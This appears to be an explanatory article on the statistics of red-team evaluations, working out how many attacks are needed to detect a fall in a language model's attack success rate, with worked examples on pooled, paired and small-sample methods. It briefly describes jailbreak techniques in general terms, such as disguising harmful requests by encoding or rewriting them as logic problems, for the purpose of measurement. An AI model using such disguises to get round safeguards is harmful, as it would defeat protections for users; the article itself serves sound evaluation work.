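# Sample sizes for detecting a drop in attack success rate between two model versions

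## Attack success rates, model versions and the logic of a test

Developers of large language models test them by attacking them, a practice known as red teaming. People or programs send a model requests designed to draw out behaviour that its developer wants to prevent, and count how often the requests succeed. The share that succeed is the attack success rate, or ASR. To learn whether a new version of a model resists attack better than the old one, a developer usually runs a set of attacks on both and compares the two rates.

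Suppose 40% of attacks succeed against the old version and 30% against the new one. The new version may be more resistant, or the drop of 10 percentage points may be due to chance. Which explanation is safer to accept depends largely on how many attacks were tried against each version. Medical researchers face the same problem when they decide how many patients a drug trial needs, and their calculation applies to attacks on models with little change.

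### Attacks, goals and judges

When counting attacks, an attack is one fixed test input, or one scripted conversation, aimed at a single harmful goal. If a human expert probes a model a hundred times, adjusting each probe to the last reply, the probes do not count as a hundred attacks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats such a campaign as a single trial, because each probe depends on the ones before it.

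An attempt is one run of an attack against one version, and a developer may run the same attack several times. A suite is the full set of attacks, which developers often divide into harm categories. A version is a model together with its settings, such as its standing instructions and the amount of randomness in its replies. If those settings change along with the model, the comparison measures the combined effect of both changes.

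A test also needs a judge to decide whether each attack succeeded. The judge can be a person, a program that searches the reply for certain phrases, or another language model. Judges make mistakes, and if they make more of them on one version than on the other, the measured ASRs can differ even when the true rates are the same.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" is a little misleading. They examine studies of jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. The figure published in these studies is usually the share of goals met. A goal is the underlying harmful request, such as a request for help building a phishing website. An attack is a particular way of putting that request, such as adding a sentence at the end or encoding the words to disguise them,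 so one goal can have many attacks.

The share of attacks that succeed can differ greatly from the share of goals reached at least once. If a suite has 50 attacks, made by wording each of 10 goals in 5 ways, and 20 attacks succeed, the share of successful attacks is 40%. The share of goals reached at least once could be anywhere from 40%, if all the successes fall on 4 goals, to 100%, if they spread over all 10.

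Practice varies on this point. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) defines ASR as the share of individual attempts that drew a harmful response, and separately gives the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. In several domains, including cyber and influence operations, attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent automated search could still draw a harmful response in most scenarios. A reader who saw only one figure would misjudge the model.

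Here, ASR means the share of attacks judged successful, with one attempt per attack unless stated otherwise. Developers can choose a different unit, but they need to use the same one for both versions. Chouldechova and colleagues liken a mismatch to a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, and enrolling more patients would not make those two rates comparable.

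### What chance does to fifty attacks

Suppose a version's true ASR is 40%, meaning that 40% of an unlimited supply of attacks would succeed. A run of 50 attacks will then produce 20 successes on average. The count in any one run will usually differ from 20, but it will be between 17 and 23 in about seven runs out of ten.

If a developer runs a second batch of 50 attacks against the same version, with nothing changed, the two ASRs will differ by 10 points or more whenever the counts differ by at least 5, as with 22 successes in one batch and 17 in the other. Under the binomial distribution, which describes counts of this kind, the probability of such a gap is about 36%. In half of those cases, the second batch has the lower count. A developer who believed that the second batch had tested a new version would therefore see an apparent improvement of 10 points or more about 18% of the time,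 even though the model was exactly as vulnerable as before.

A measured attack success rate depends partly on chance, both in which attacks are in the batch and in how the model replies, since it can refuse an attack on one attempt and comply on the next. Setting the randomness of the replies to zero does not fully remove this second source of chance. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that rounding errors can still change a model's replies depending on the hardware and on which other requests the computer is processing at the same time.

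### False alarms, power and the minimum detectable drop

A statistical test is a rule, fixed before the data are collected, for deciding when a gap is too large to attribute to chance. It assumes that the two versions have the same true ASR (the null hypothesis) and calculates how often a gap as large as the one observed would occur under that assumption.

With 50 attacks per version, a workable rule is to declare a difference when the counts of successful attacks differ by 10 or more, which is 20 percentage points. If both versions have a true ASR of 40%, a developer using this rule will declare a difference about 5% of the time. This false alarm rate is also called the significance level, the type I error rate or α. The 5% level is a convention. Kübler and colleagues use it but remark that the number has no deeper meaning, and *Hypothesis testing, type I and type II errors* (Banerjee, Chitnis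 and colleagues, 2009) gives 1% to 10% as the usual range in medicine.

The opposite mistake is to miss a real difference. A test's power is the probability that it finds a difference of a stated size when one exists. Suppose the true ASR has fallen from 40% to 30%. The expected gap is then 5 successes, but the developer declares a drop only if the gap is at least 10. Chance widens the gap that much only about one time in six, so the test's power against this drop is about 17%. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, which, like the 5% threshold, is only a convention.

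A result of "no significant difference" carries little information when power is low. Banerjee and colleagues warn that such a result does not mean there is no effect. In this case, the test would miss a real 10-point improvement five times out of six.

Power is calculated for a drop of a particular size, and larger drops are easier to detect. The minimum detectable drop is the smallest true drop that the suite detects with the stated power, typically 80%. It is larger than the smallest observed gap that counts as significant. If the true drop were equal to that gap, chance would push the observed gap below the significance threshold about half the time, so power would be only about 50%.

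Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests two uses for this quantity, which he calls the minimum detectable effect. Someone designing a new suite can choose the effect that matters and calculate how many test items are needed to detect it. Someone with a suite of fixed size can calculate the smallest effect it will detect and decide whether the comparison is worth running. Neither use works well after the test has been run, so Kaur's reporting template asks evaluators to specify the figure in advance. No formula determines how small an improvement would still be worth knowing about, so the developer has to judge this.

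### One-sided and two-sided tests

The rule of ten is a two-sided test because it counts a gap in either direction. A developer who cares only about improvement could use a one-sided test, which checks only for a fall in ASR. The whole 5% allowance for false alarms then applies to that direction, so with 50 attacks per version, the threshold drops from 10 fewer successes to 9. Power to detect the fall from 40% to 30% rises from about 17% to about 23%.

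The general formula shows the saving in attacks most clearly. The required number of attacks, n, is proportional to a multiplier calculated from two points on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, both measured in standard errors. A standard error is the typical distance, due to chance alone, between an estimate and the true value.

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the observed drop must exceed 1.960 standard errors. For 80% power, the true drop must lie a further 0.8416 standard errors beyond that threshold, so that four results in five land on the right side of it. The sum is squared, because halving the standard error takes four times as many attacks:

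- Two-sided: (1.960 + 0.8416)² = 7.85
- One-sided: (1.645 + 0.8416)² = 6.18

The one-sided test therefore needs about 21% fewer attacks than the two-sided test, whatever the rates. Kaur's figures for a much rarer harm show the same reduction. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes 3,679 prompts per version with a one-sided test and 4,670 with a two-sided test.

The drawback of a one-sided test for a drop is that it cannot detect a rise. If the true attack success rate has risen from 40% in the old version to 55% in the new one, the result is "no significant drop", which is also the usual result when nothing has changed.

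Whether a one-sided test is enough depends on what the developer would do next. *A randomized, controlled, prospective trial to evaluate the haemostatic effect of Lyostypt* justifies its one-sided test this way. The trial compared a new product for stopping bleeding with the standard one, and surgeons would keep the standard whether the new product did worse or equally well. There was therefore no reason to recruit extra patients to tell those two outcomes apart. *How do you design randomised trials for smaller populations?* extends the argument to most trials that set out to show that one treatment is better than another.

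The argument for a one-sided test applies only partly to models. It holds for a developer testing an optional safety filter, who will discard the filter unless it lowers the attack success rate. It fails for a developer about to release a new version that is better at coding or cheaper to run. That developer might well release a version that is no more resistant than the old one, but would want to stop if it had become easier to attack. Because a worse result and no change then call for different actions, the right test is two-sided. This seems to be the more common situation in general comparisons of model versions, so the fall from 40% to 30% is tested two-sided, at the 5% level with 80% power.

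A one-sided test can also be used in the other direction. Kübler and colleagues test only whether a model has lost accuracy after engineers have made it cheaper to run. A developer has to pick the side before looking at the results. Applying the threshold of 9 in whichever direction the data lean raises the false alarm rate from the one-sided rule's 4% to about 8%. Banerjee and colleagues say that switching sides in this way to reduce the sample size and the P value is a sign of lacking scientific integrity.

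### These attacks, or attacks like them

A developer may want to test whether the attack success rate fell on the attacks in the suite or across the wider population of attacks that the suite represents.

The attack success rate (ASR) can fall on the attacks tested without falling on other attacks of the same kind. Suppose each version always gives the same reply to the same attack, and the number of successes in a suite of 50 falls from 20 to 15. The ASR on those 50 attacks has fallen by 10 percentage points, and no statistical test is needed to establish that. It might not have fallen on another 50 attacks of the same kind, because the suite might happen to contain several attacks that the new version handles unusually well.

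*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider margins of error because they account for the choice of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

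For a developer who has patched a list of known exploits, the right question may be whether the exploits on that list now succeed less often. But the claim that a new version "resists attacks better" also covers attacks outside the test suite, and the usual sample-size formulas address this broader question.

Miller assumes that a test's items were drawn at random from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population" of items. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to his paper, calls this population a "question universe" and describes separating a model's skill from chance in the selection of questions. Under this assumption, a standard error describes how much the result might have changed with a different selection of items. The assumption is also the reason to expect the conclusion to hold for a new test with the same spread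 of difficulty.

The attacks in a hand-written suite are not a random sample from any population. Kübler and colleagues describe the examples in ordinary benchmarks as "potentially hand curated" but still model them as independent random draws. This assumption fits attacks even less well, because attack writers produce variations on an idea that worked. The attacks therefore resemble one another and contain less information than their number suggests. The writers also decide how many attacks each category gets, and the overall ASR depends on that choice.

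The prompts in a category may not match its label. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a public set of 160 prompts, ten for each of 16 categories taken from the usage policies of major AI companies. They judged that complying with one of the ten "Political Activities" prompts would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven prompts were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A lower ASR on those ten prompts would be hard to interpret as greater safety.

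Real attackers may also behave quite differently from suite authors. Kaur compared the prompts in two public suites, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the suite prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is limited evidence about real attackers, because the queries came from ordinary conversations and a good attack suite should differ from those. A better test would compare the suites with real attack traffic, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of it.

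The assumption is still defensible if the population is the attacks that the same team would have written with the same instructions on another occasion. A significant drop then supports the claim that the new version does better against attacks of that sort, but not a claim about attackers in general.

Even the modest reading does not hold if the team used the old version to build its attacks and kept the ones that worked. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, developed on the same system they target, from transfer attacks, developed on a different one. A suite tuned on the old version consists of direct attacks on that version and transfer attacks on the new one. Its ASR can fall from 40% to 30% just because the new version is different, and a larger suite built in the same way would only make the misleading result more precise. The team can avoid this problem by writing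 the attacks without consulting either version, or by spending the same effort tuning them against each.

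## Separate attacks for each version: the standard error and the sample size

The simplest design tests each version on its own independent sample of attacks. A developer with access to both versions can usually estimate the difference more precisely by running the same attacks on each. But the calculations for other designs build on the one for separate samples, which is also the only one available to someone who has just two published rates. Miller notes that an analyst can test the difference between two independently reported scores even if the reports used different random subsets of the questions.

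### The standard error of one rate and of a difference

Score each attack 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true ASR is p, the average score is p, so a successful attack lies 1 − p above the average and a failed one lies p below it. The variance of a single attack is the average squared distance from p:

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

This is 0.24 when the ASR is 40% and 0.21 when it is 30%. It peaks at 0.25 when the ASR is 50% and falls towards zero as the ASR approaches 0% or 100%, because nearly all attacks then have the same outcome.

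The measured ASR is the sum of n such scores divided by n. If the attacks are independent, the variance of the sum is n × p(1 − p). Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that. For 50 attacks and a true ASR of 40%, it is √(0.24/50), or 6.9 percentage points.

A drop is the difference between two measured rates, and each has its own chance error. Call the error in the old version's rate a and the error in the new version's rate b. The error in the drop is a − b, and its square is a² + b² − 2ab. When the two samples are independent, knowing that a is too high reveals nothing about b, so the product ab averages out to zero. The variances therefore add, even though the rates are subtracted:

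standard error of the drop = √[p1(1 − p1)/n1 + p2(1 − p2)/n2]

Here p1 and n1 are the old version's true ASR and number of attacks, and p2 and n2 are the new version's. With 50 attacks per version and true rates of 40% and 30%, the standard error is √(0.0048 + 0.0042), or 9.5 points. The true drop of 10 points is barely larger than the typical error in measuring it. If you run the same attacks on both versions, ab usually does not average zero, so the standard error has to be calculated differently.

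### From the standard error to the number of attacks

A two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power requires a true drop δ of 2.80 standard errors, the sum of the 1.960 and 0.8416 given earlier. With n attacks per version, that means:

δ = 2.80 × √{[p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / n}

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the sample size:

n per version = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / δ²

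For the drop from 40% to 30%, the two variances are 0.24 and 0.21, which add up to 0.45, and the square of the drop is 0.10² = 0.01. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.45 / 0.01 = 353.25, which rounds up to 354 attacks per version, or 708 in all. With 354 attacks per version, the standard error of the drop is 3.57 points. The developer declares a difference if the observed drop exceeds 7.0 points, which is 3.0 points below the expected drop of 10.

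The same steps give the other cases:

| Fall in ASR | Drop (δ) | Sum of the two variances | Attacks per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 30% | 0.10 | 0.4500 | 354 |
| 40% to 20% | 0.20 | 0.4000 | 79 |
| 20% to 10% | 0.10 | 0.2500 | 197 |
| 10% to 5% | 0.05 | 0.1375 | 432 |

Because δ is squared, halving the drop roughly quadruples the number of attacks needed, as *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) points out for clinical trials. Detecting a fall from 40% to 35% takes 1,468 attacks per version, slightly more than four times the 354 needed for a fall to 30%, because the variance is slightly larger at 35% than at 30%. Even detecting a drop of 9 points from 40%, rather than 10, raises the number from 354 to 440 per version.

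The required sample size also depends on the starting rate. Detecting a drop of 10 points takes 354 attacks per version from an ASR of 40% but only 197 from 20%, where the variance is lower. The pattern reverses if the goal is to detect a halving of the ASR. That takes 79 attacks per version from 40% and 432 from 10%, because half of a low rate is a small number of points.

The developer has to supply p1 and p2 before running the comparison. Earlier tests of the old version may give a fair estimate of p1, and p2 is p1 minus the smallest drop worth detecting. If p1 is very uncertain, Hickey and colleagues advise calculating n for several plausible scenarios and taking the largest. For a 10-point drop, n is largest when the rate falls from 55% to 45%, which takes 389 attacks per version.

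A stricter test changes only the multiplier. *The experimental design of postmortem studies* gives a multiplier of 10.51 for 90% power at the 5% level, which raises the requirement for the main case from 354 to 473. For 80% power at the 1% level, the multiplier is 11.68 and the requirement is 526.

The two samples can differ in size. If the developer has already run 1,000 attacks on the old version, that version contributes only 0.24/1,000 to the variance, and the new version needs 204 attacks instead of 354. Adding more data on the old version helps less and less. Even if the developer knew the old rate exactly, the new version would still need 165 attacks. These savings apply only if the old results came from the same kind of attacks and the same judge.

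### Why published sample sizes differ by a few units

Many textbooks give 356 attacks for the fall from 40% to 30%. They use a slightly different variance for the first part of the calculation. The significance threshold applies to a world in which the two versions have the same ASR, so these textbooks set it using a single pooled rate, p̄, the average of p1 and p2. They keep the separate variances for the part that concerns power, since power assumes that the rates differ. Hickey and colleagues give this version:

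n per version = {1.960 × √[2p̄(1 − p̄)] + 0.8416 × √[p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)]}² / δ²

In the main case, p̄ is 0.35, so 2p̄(1 − p̄) is 0.455, while the separate variances sum to 0.45. The pooled formula gives 355.9, which rounds up to 356. For the other three rows of the table, it gives 82, 199 and 435.

Authors do not always make clear which formula they used. *Multidisciplinary perspectives on pediatric nurse prescribing*, a survey of hospital staff, states the unpooled formula for comparing support rates of 65% and 45%. That formula gives 94 people per group, but the paper reports 96, which is the result of the pooled formula.

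Rounding also lowers the sample size slightly: using 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 gives a multiplier of 7.84 and a sample size of 353. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power*, a table from a brain research unit in Cambridge, lists 358 for the same two rates, which is higher than the unrounded result.

A continuity correction makes a larger difference, raising the requirement in the main case to 376. It adjusts for using a smooth normal curve to approximate a count of successes, which moves in whole steps. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, from an Indian institute for veterinary epidemiology, describes the corrected formula as the most conservative of its three normal-approximation methods. The corrected figure is safer for a developer who plans to analyse the results with a similarly cautious test. Otherwise, the choice between 354, 356 and 358 hardly matters. If the old version's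 ASR were 45% rather than 40%, the requirement for a 10-point drop would rise to 373, a bigger change than the differences between those three figures.

### Overlapping intervals are not a test

Developers often report each ASR with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The usual interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the two intervals overlap, readers tend to conclude that the difference could easily be chance.

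Suppose 142 of 354 attacks succeed against the old version and 113 of another 354 succeed against the new one. The 95% intervals for the two success rates, 35.0% to 45.2% and 27.1% to 36.8%, overlap. But the drop is 8.2 percentage points with a standard error of 3.6, so it is about 2.3 standard errors from zero and significant at the 5% level. The 95% interval for the drop runs from 1.1 to 15.2 points.

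Checking by eye whether the intervals overlap amounts to adding the two standard errors, but independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If each rate has a standard error of 1 point, the intervals separate only when the rates are 3.92 points apart, while the test requires 1.96 × √2, or 2.77 points. A developer who waited for the intervals to separate would have a false alarm rate of about 0.6% instead of 5%, but with 354 attacks per version, power in the main case would fall from 80% to about 51%. Restoring 80% power would take 588 attacks per version.

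The mistake is common among people who work with data. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* describes several informal polls in which a large majority of scientists wrongly judged one pair of bars to be statistically equivalent because their error bars overlapped. If a chart has to show two separate intervals, narrower ones make the visual check more accurate. In simulations, *Contrasting Diversity Values* found that overlap between 84% intervals best matched a two-sided test at the 5% level. An interval for the drop itself needs no such adjustment.

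### Cohen's h

The sample-size formula needs two rates because the variance depends on the rate. Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions, avoids this by first converting each rate to a scale on which the variance is almost constant. The conversion is φ = 2 × arcsin(√p), with the angle in radians, and h is the difference between the two converted rates. On this scale a measured rate has a variance of roughly 1/n, whatever p is. The difference between two independent rates then has a variance of 2/n, and the requirement becomes:

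n per version = 2 × 7.85 / h²

An ASR of 40% converts to 1.369 and an ASR of 30% to 1.159, so h is 0.210 and n is 356. For the other rows of the table, this method gives 81, 195 and 424, all within about 3% of the main formula's results.

Power calculators often take h as an input, and some studies of language models state their power in terms of h. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that detecting an h of 0.20 takes about 393 items per group, and that its own 200 per group could detect an h of 0.28 or more. For attack success rates, an h of 0.28 could be a fall from 40% to 27% or from 10% to about 3%. A developer would probably regard those as quite different improvements, so a statement of power is easier to use if it gives the two rates.

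The conventional labels for effect sizes (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large) also cause confusion. *Characterization of the gut microbiome in Alzheimer disease and mild cognitive impairment* planned to detect a difference between 70% and 20% and called it "a medium effect size of 0.5". But 0.5 is the plain difference between the rates. The corresponding h is 1.06, well above Cohen's 0.8 for a large effect. A planner who entered 0.5 as h would get 63 participants per group instead of the 12 that the study calculated.

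### Where the normal approximation fails

All these formulas rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), according to which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell-shaped curve, whatever the individual results look like. The curve fits poorly with few attacks or with rates near 0% or 100%, because the count of successes can only be a whole number and its distribution is lopsided near the ends of the scale. The standard error is also an estimate, calculated from the measured rate. If a low rate is measured as even lower by chance, the standard error shrinks too, which makes the interval too narrow.

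If no attack succeeds, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the developer had proved that no attack could succeed.

That study's planned 12 participants per group were too few. For 70% against 20%, the MRC CBU table lists 16 per group, a third more, although its figure for the main case is only about 1% above the formula's. With 12 per group, Fisher's exact test, a cautious test for small samples, would have about 61% power, not 80%.

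Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that a popular rule of thumb, which treats 30 samples per group as enough for the normal approximation, does not carry over well to ASRs, even though an ASR is also a mean, of zeros and ones. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, for example, applies the rule to comparing two group means and considers the approximation appropriate when each group has at least 30 members.

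They ran simulations with known true success rates to measure coverage, which is how often an interval contains the true rate. They drew 100 true rates, spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and for each rate generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They ran this whole experiment, with its 80,000 simulated evaluations, five times. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals based on the CLT contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse in smaller samples. Bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, also had coverage below 95%.

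They then compared two independent models, as in an unpaired comparison of versions. Coverage of the CLT interval for the difference again fell far below its target when there were few questions. Replacing the normal curve with the wider t-distribution, a common remedy, improved coverage but made the intervals too wide to be useful, with widths above 100 percentage points in the smallest samples.

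The figure of 92.5% is an average over all possible rates, and coverage varies widely among them. Under the binomial distribution, the usual 95% interval from 100 attacks covers a true ASR of 40% about 94.8% of the time, but a true ASR of 5% only about 88% of the time. The simulation therefore gives little reason to distrust the normal approximation for 100 attacks when the ASR is near 40%, but more reason than the average suggests when a version already resists most attacks.

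### Methods for small samples

For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval contains every candidate rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, where the standard error is calculated from p rather than from the measured rate. The interval therefore always has some width. If none of 30 attacks succeeds, it runs from 0% to 11.4%. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of language models with 30 replies per condition, gives the same range.

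Other work supports this choice. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the usual interval's coverage was consistently below 95%, while the Wilson interval's was mostly within 2.5 points of 95%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval as the default for results with two outcomes.

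Two separate Wilson intervals still do not test a drop, for the reason given above. There are several methods that do.

**Fisher's exact test** treats the total number of successes as fixed and calculates how often chance alone would divide them between the versions at least as unevenly as observed. The false alarm rate never exceeds the chosen level, however small the sample, but it is often well below that level, which lowers the test's power. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) used this test to compare the share of attack runs that got through different defences for AI agents. An interval for the odds ratio based on Fisher's test can be infinitely wide, which happened in 17% of Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with 10 questions and 1.9% of those with 100.

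**Newcombe's interval** combines two Wilson intervals into an interval for the drop. If the Wilson limits are l1 and u1 for the old version and l2 and u2 for the new one, and p1 and p2 now stand for the measured rates, then:

- lower limit = (p1 − p2) − √[(p1 − l1)² + (u2 − p2)²]
- upper limit = (p1 − p2) + √[(u1 − p1)² + (p2 − l2)²]

Bowyer and colleagues acknowledge that this method is better than the CLT interval but consider it harder to implement. However, each limit takes only one line of a spreadsheet once the two Wilson intervals are known.

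**A Bayesian comparison** starts from a prior, which is how plausible each rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible. After S successes in n attacks, the updated distribution for the ASR is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + n − S. The developer draws a few thousand random values from each version's distribution, subtracts them in pairs, and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. The probability that the ASR has fallen is the share of pairs in which the new version's value is lower. Bowyer and colleagues recommend this method for comparing two models on little data.

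However, their main simulation favours the Bayesian method, because they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method takes as its prior. The method then has the right coverage on average almost by construction. They also ran simulations in which the prior did not match the distribution of the true rates. Bayesian intervals for a single rate were then sometimes too wide, but the problem faded fairly quickly with more data, and coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the CLT intervals. The uniform prior also treats the two versions' rates as unrelated, which is an odd assumption for two versions of one model.

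The choice of method can decide a borderline result. Suppose 20 of 50 attacks succeed against the old version and 11 of another 50 succeed against the new one. The P value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the true rates were equal.

| Method | Result for 20 and 11 successes out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Normal test, separate variances | P = 0.047 |
| Normal test, pooled variance | P = 0.052 |
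| Fisher's exact test | P = 0.083 |
| Newcombe's 95% interval for the drop | −0.1 to 34.6 points |
| Bayesian comparison, uniform priors | about 97% probability that the ASR fell |

Only the first method gives a significant drop. The Bayesian figure of 97% is nearly the same result as the P value of 0.052, though it may sound like stronger evidence. The remaining 3% corresponds to one tail of the distribution, and the two-sided P value counts both. Because the methods' results are so close, a developer needs to choose a method before seeing them.

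### When the central limit theorem is good enough

Miller recommends using the central limit theorem to calculate standard errors and considers bootstrapping unnecessary in ordinary cases. He gives no minimum sample size for using the theorem, requiring only "a large number of questions". He also suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000 questions, but his reason is statistical power, not the accuracy of the approximation.

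Bowyer and colleagues agree that the CLT works well with thousands of questions, but they object, in the paper's full title, to using it with "fewer than a few hundred". They chose that vague wording to avoid suggesting an exact cut-off. So the two recommendations agree at 1,000 attacks per version and clearly conflict at 100 or fewer. They begin to differ at a few hundred, the range that includes the main case.

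At 354 attacks per version and rates of 30% to 40%, the conflict makes little practical difference. For the earlier result of 142 successes against 113, both normal tests and Fisher's exact test give P values between 0.02 and 0.03. The planning formula is reasonably accurate even at 50 attacks per version, where it gives about 18% power to detect the fall from 40% to 30%, close to the 17% calculated from the exact probabilities.

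Bowyer and colleagues also argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and perform no worse in large samples. This is a good reason to analyse the results with a small-sample method whatever the size of the suite, but a weaker reason to abandon the normal formula for planning, because the developer has to guess the two rates anyway. It is sensible to plan with the normal formula when it gives a sample size of a few hundred attacks and the rates are moderate. When it gives only a few dozen, or when either rate is close to zero, the developer can check the plan by simulating the comparison a few thousand times with the intended test and counting how often the test detects the drop.

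## The same attacks on both versions: how pairing changes the sample size

A developer who has both versions can run every attack on each of them, which removes one source of random error. If the versions are tested on separate samples, one may happen to face more of the easy attacks that succeed against almost any model, inflating its measured ASR. An unusually easy set of shared attacks raises both measured rates, so much of the error cancels when the developer subtracts one from the other.

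The attacks must be worded identically for both versions. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested defences for language models against disguised harmful requests, some of which a language model had rewritten as problems in formal logic. Because the rewriting model might not produce the same text twice, they disguised each request once and used that text in every condition. If a program rewrites each attack separately for each version, the two attacks still share a goal, but the differences in wording bring back some of the chance variation that pairing removes.

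### Four possible outcomes

An attack that runs against both versions can succeed against both, against neither, or against only one of them. For 200 attacks and ASRs of 40% and 30%, the counts might look like this:

| | Succeeds against new version | Fails against new version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds against old version** | 46 | b = 34 | 80 |
| **Fails against old version** | c = 14 | 106 | 120 |
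| **Total** | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The old version's ASR is (46 + 34)/200 and the new version's is (46 + 14)/200. The 46 attacks that succeeded against both versions cancel in the subtraction, and the 106 that failed against both never entered it:

drop = (b − c)/n = (34 − 14)/200 = 10 percentage points

Only the 48 discordant attacks, which succeed against one version and fail against the other, contribute to the difference. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) calls an item that only the new method gets right a fix and one that only the old method gets right a break. In its worked example of 20 items, 8 fixes and 1 break produce a gain of 35 percentage points. For attacks, b is the number of fixes and c is the number of breaks.

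The same drop can result from very different changes. Twenty fixes and no breaks would also lower the ASR from 40% to 30%, and so would 60 fixes and 40 breaks. In the second case, the new version is vulnerable to 40 attacks that failed against the old one, which a developer would want to know regardless of the overall rate.

### The variance of a paired drop

Give each attack a score of 1 if it is a fix, −1 if it is a break and 0 if both versions had the same outcome. The average score is the drop, δ. The variance of a score is the average of its square minus the square of its average. The square is 1 for every discordant attack and 0 for every other, so its average is simply the share of attacks that are discordant. That gives:

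variance of one attack's score = discordant share − δ²

standard error of the drop = √[(discordant share − δ²)/n]

In the table above, the discordant share is 48/200, or 0.24, and the standard error is √[(0.24 − 0.01)/200], or 3.4 percentage points. Two separate samples of 200 attacks would give a standard error of 4.7 points.

The same variance can be written in terms of the correlation between the two outcomes. When each version faced its own attacks, the product of the two chance errors averaged zero and dropped out of the calculation. With shared attacks, it usually averages more than zero, because an attack that beats one version tends to beat the other. The covariance measures this tendency. It is the share of attacks that succeed against both versions minus p1 × p2, the share that would do so if the outcomes were unrelated. Dividing the covariance by √[p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)] puts it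 on a scale that cannot go beyond −1 or 1, and the result is the correlation, ρ. The variance is then the unpaired sum with a deduction:

variance of one attack's score = p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2) − 2ρ√[p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)]

In the example, 23% of attacks succeed against both versions, compared with the 12% expected if the outcomes were independent. The covariance is therefore 0.23 − 0.12 = 0.11, and the correlation ρ is 0.11/0.2245 = 0.49. The variance of the difference is 0.45 − 2 × 0.11 = 0.23, as before.

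The two expressions are always equal. The discordant share equals p1 + p2 minus twice the share of attacks that succeed against both versions. Subtracting (p1 − p2)² and rearranging gives the expression with ρ. Once the results are in, the discordant share is easier to use because it requires only the counts b and c. For planning, the developer can assume either a correlation or a number of fixes and breaks.

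### The required number of attacks

As with separate samples, a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power needs a true drop of 2.80 standard errors. Putting in the paired standard error and solving for n gives:

n = 7.85 × (discordant share − δ²)/δ²

A developer might expect a patch to stop 15% of attacks while letting in 5% that used to fail. The discordant share is then 0.20 and the drop is 0.10, so the comparison needs 7.85 × 0.19/0.01 attacks, or 150. Estimating these two percentages is probably easier than guessing a correlation, although it requires the same knowledge of how the versions differ.

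Connor proposed a refinement in 1987, in *Sample size for testing differences in proportions for the paired-sample design*. As in the pooled formula for separate samples, the significance threshold assumes no true drop, so the δ² in the variance stays only in the half of the calculation that concerns power. The manual for Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a command in a widely used statistics program, gives the result as:

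n = [1.960 × √(discordant share) + 0.8416 × √(discordant share − δ²)]²/δ²

For the fall from 40% to 30%, the two formulas give these requirements:

| Correlation (ρ) | Fixes | Breaks | Attacks, simple formula | Attacks, Connor's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.0% | 18.0% | 354 | 359 |
| 0.25 | 22.4% | 12.4% | 266 | 271 |
| 0.50 | 16.8% | 6.8% | 177 | 183 |
| 0.75 | 11.2% | 1.2% | 89 | 95 |
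| 0.80 (maximum) | 10.0% | 0% | 71 | 77 |

The simple column uses the multiplier 7.849, because at ρ = 0.50 rounding it to 7.85 tips the answer from 177 to 178.

Connor's refinement adds five or six attacks in each row, which is 1% of the requirement at the top of the table and 8% at the bottom. Lachin (1992), in *Power and sample size evaluation for the McNemar test*, compared several such formulas with exact power calculations. He found that Connor's was fairly accurate and usually gave slightly more pairs than necessary. The more detailed version of Miettinen's formula was also fairly accurate but could give slightly too few. Connor's formula is therefore the safer choice for a developer who wants at least 80% power.

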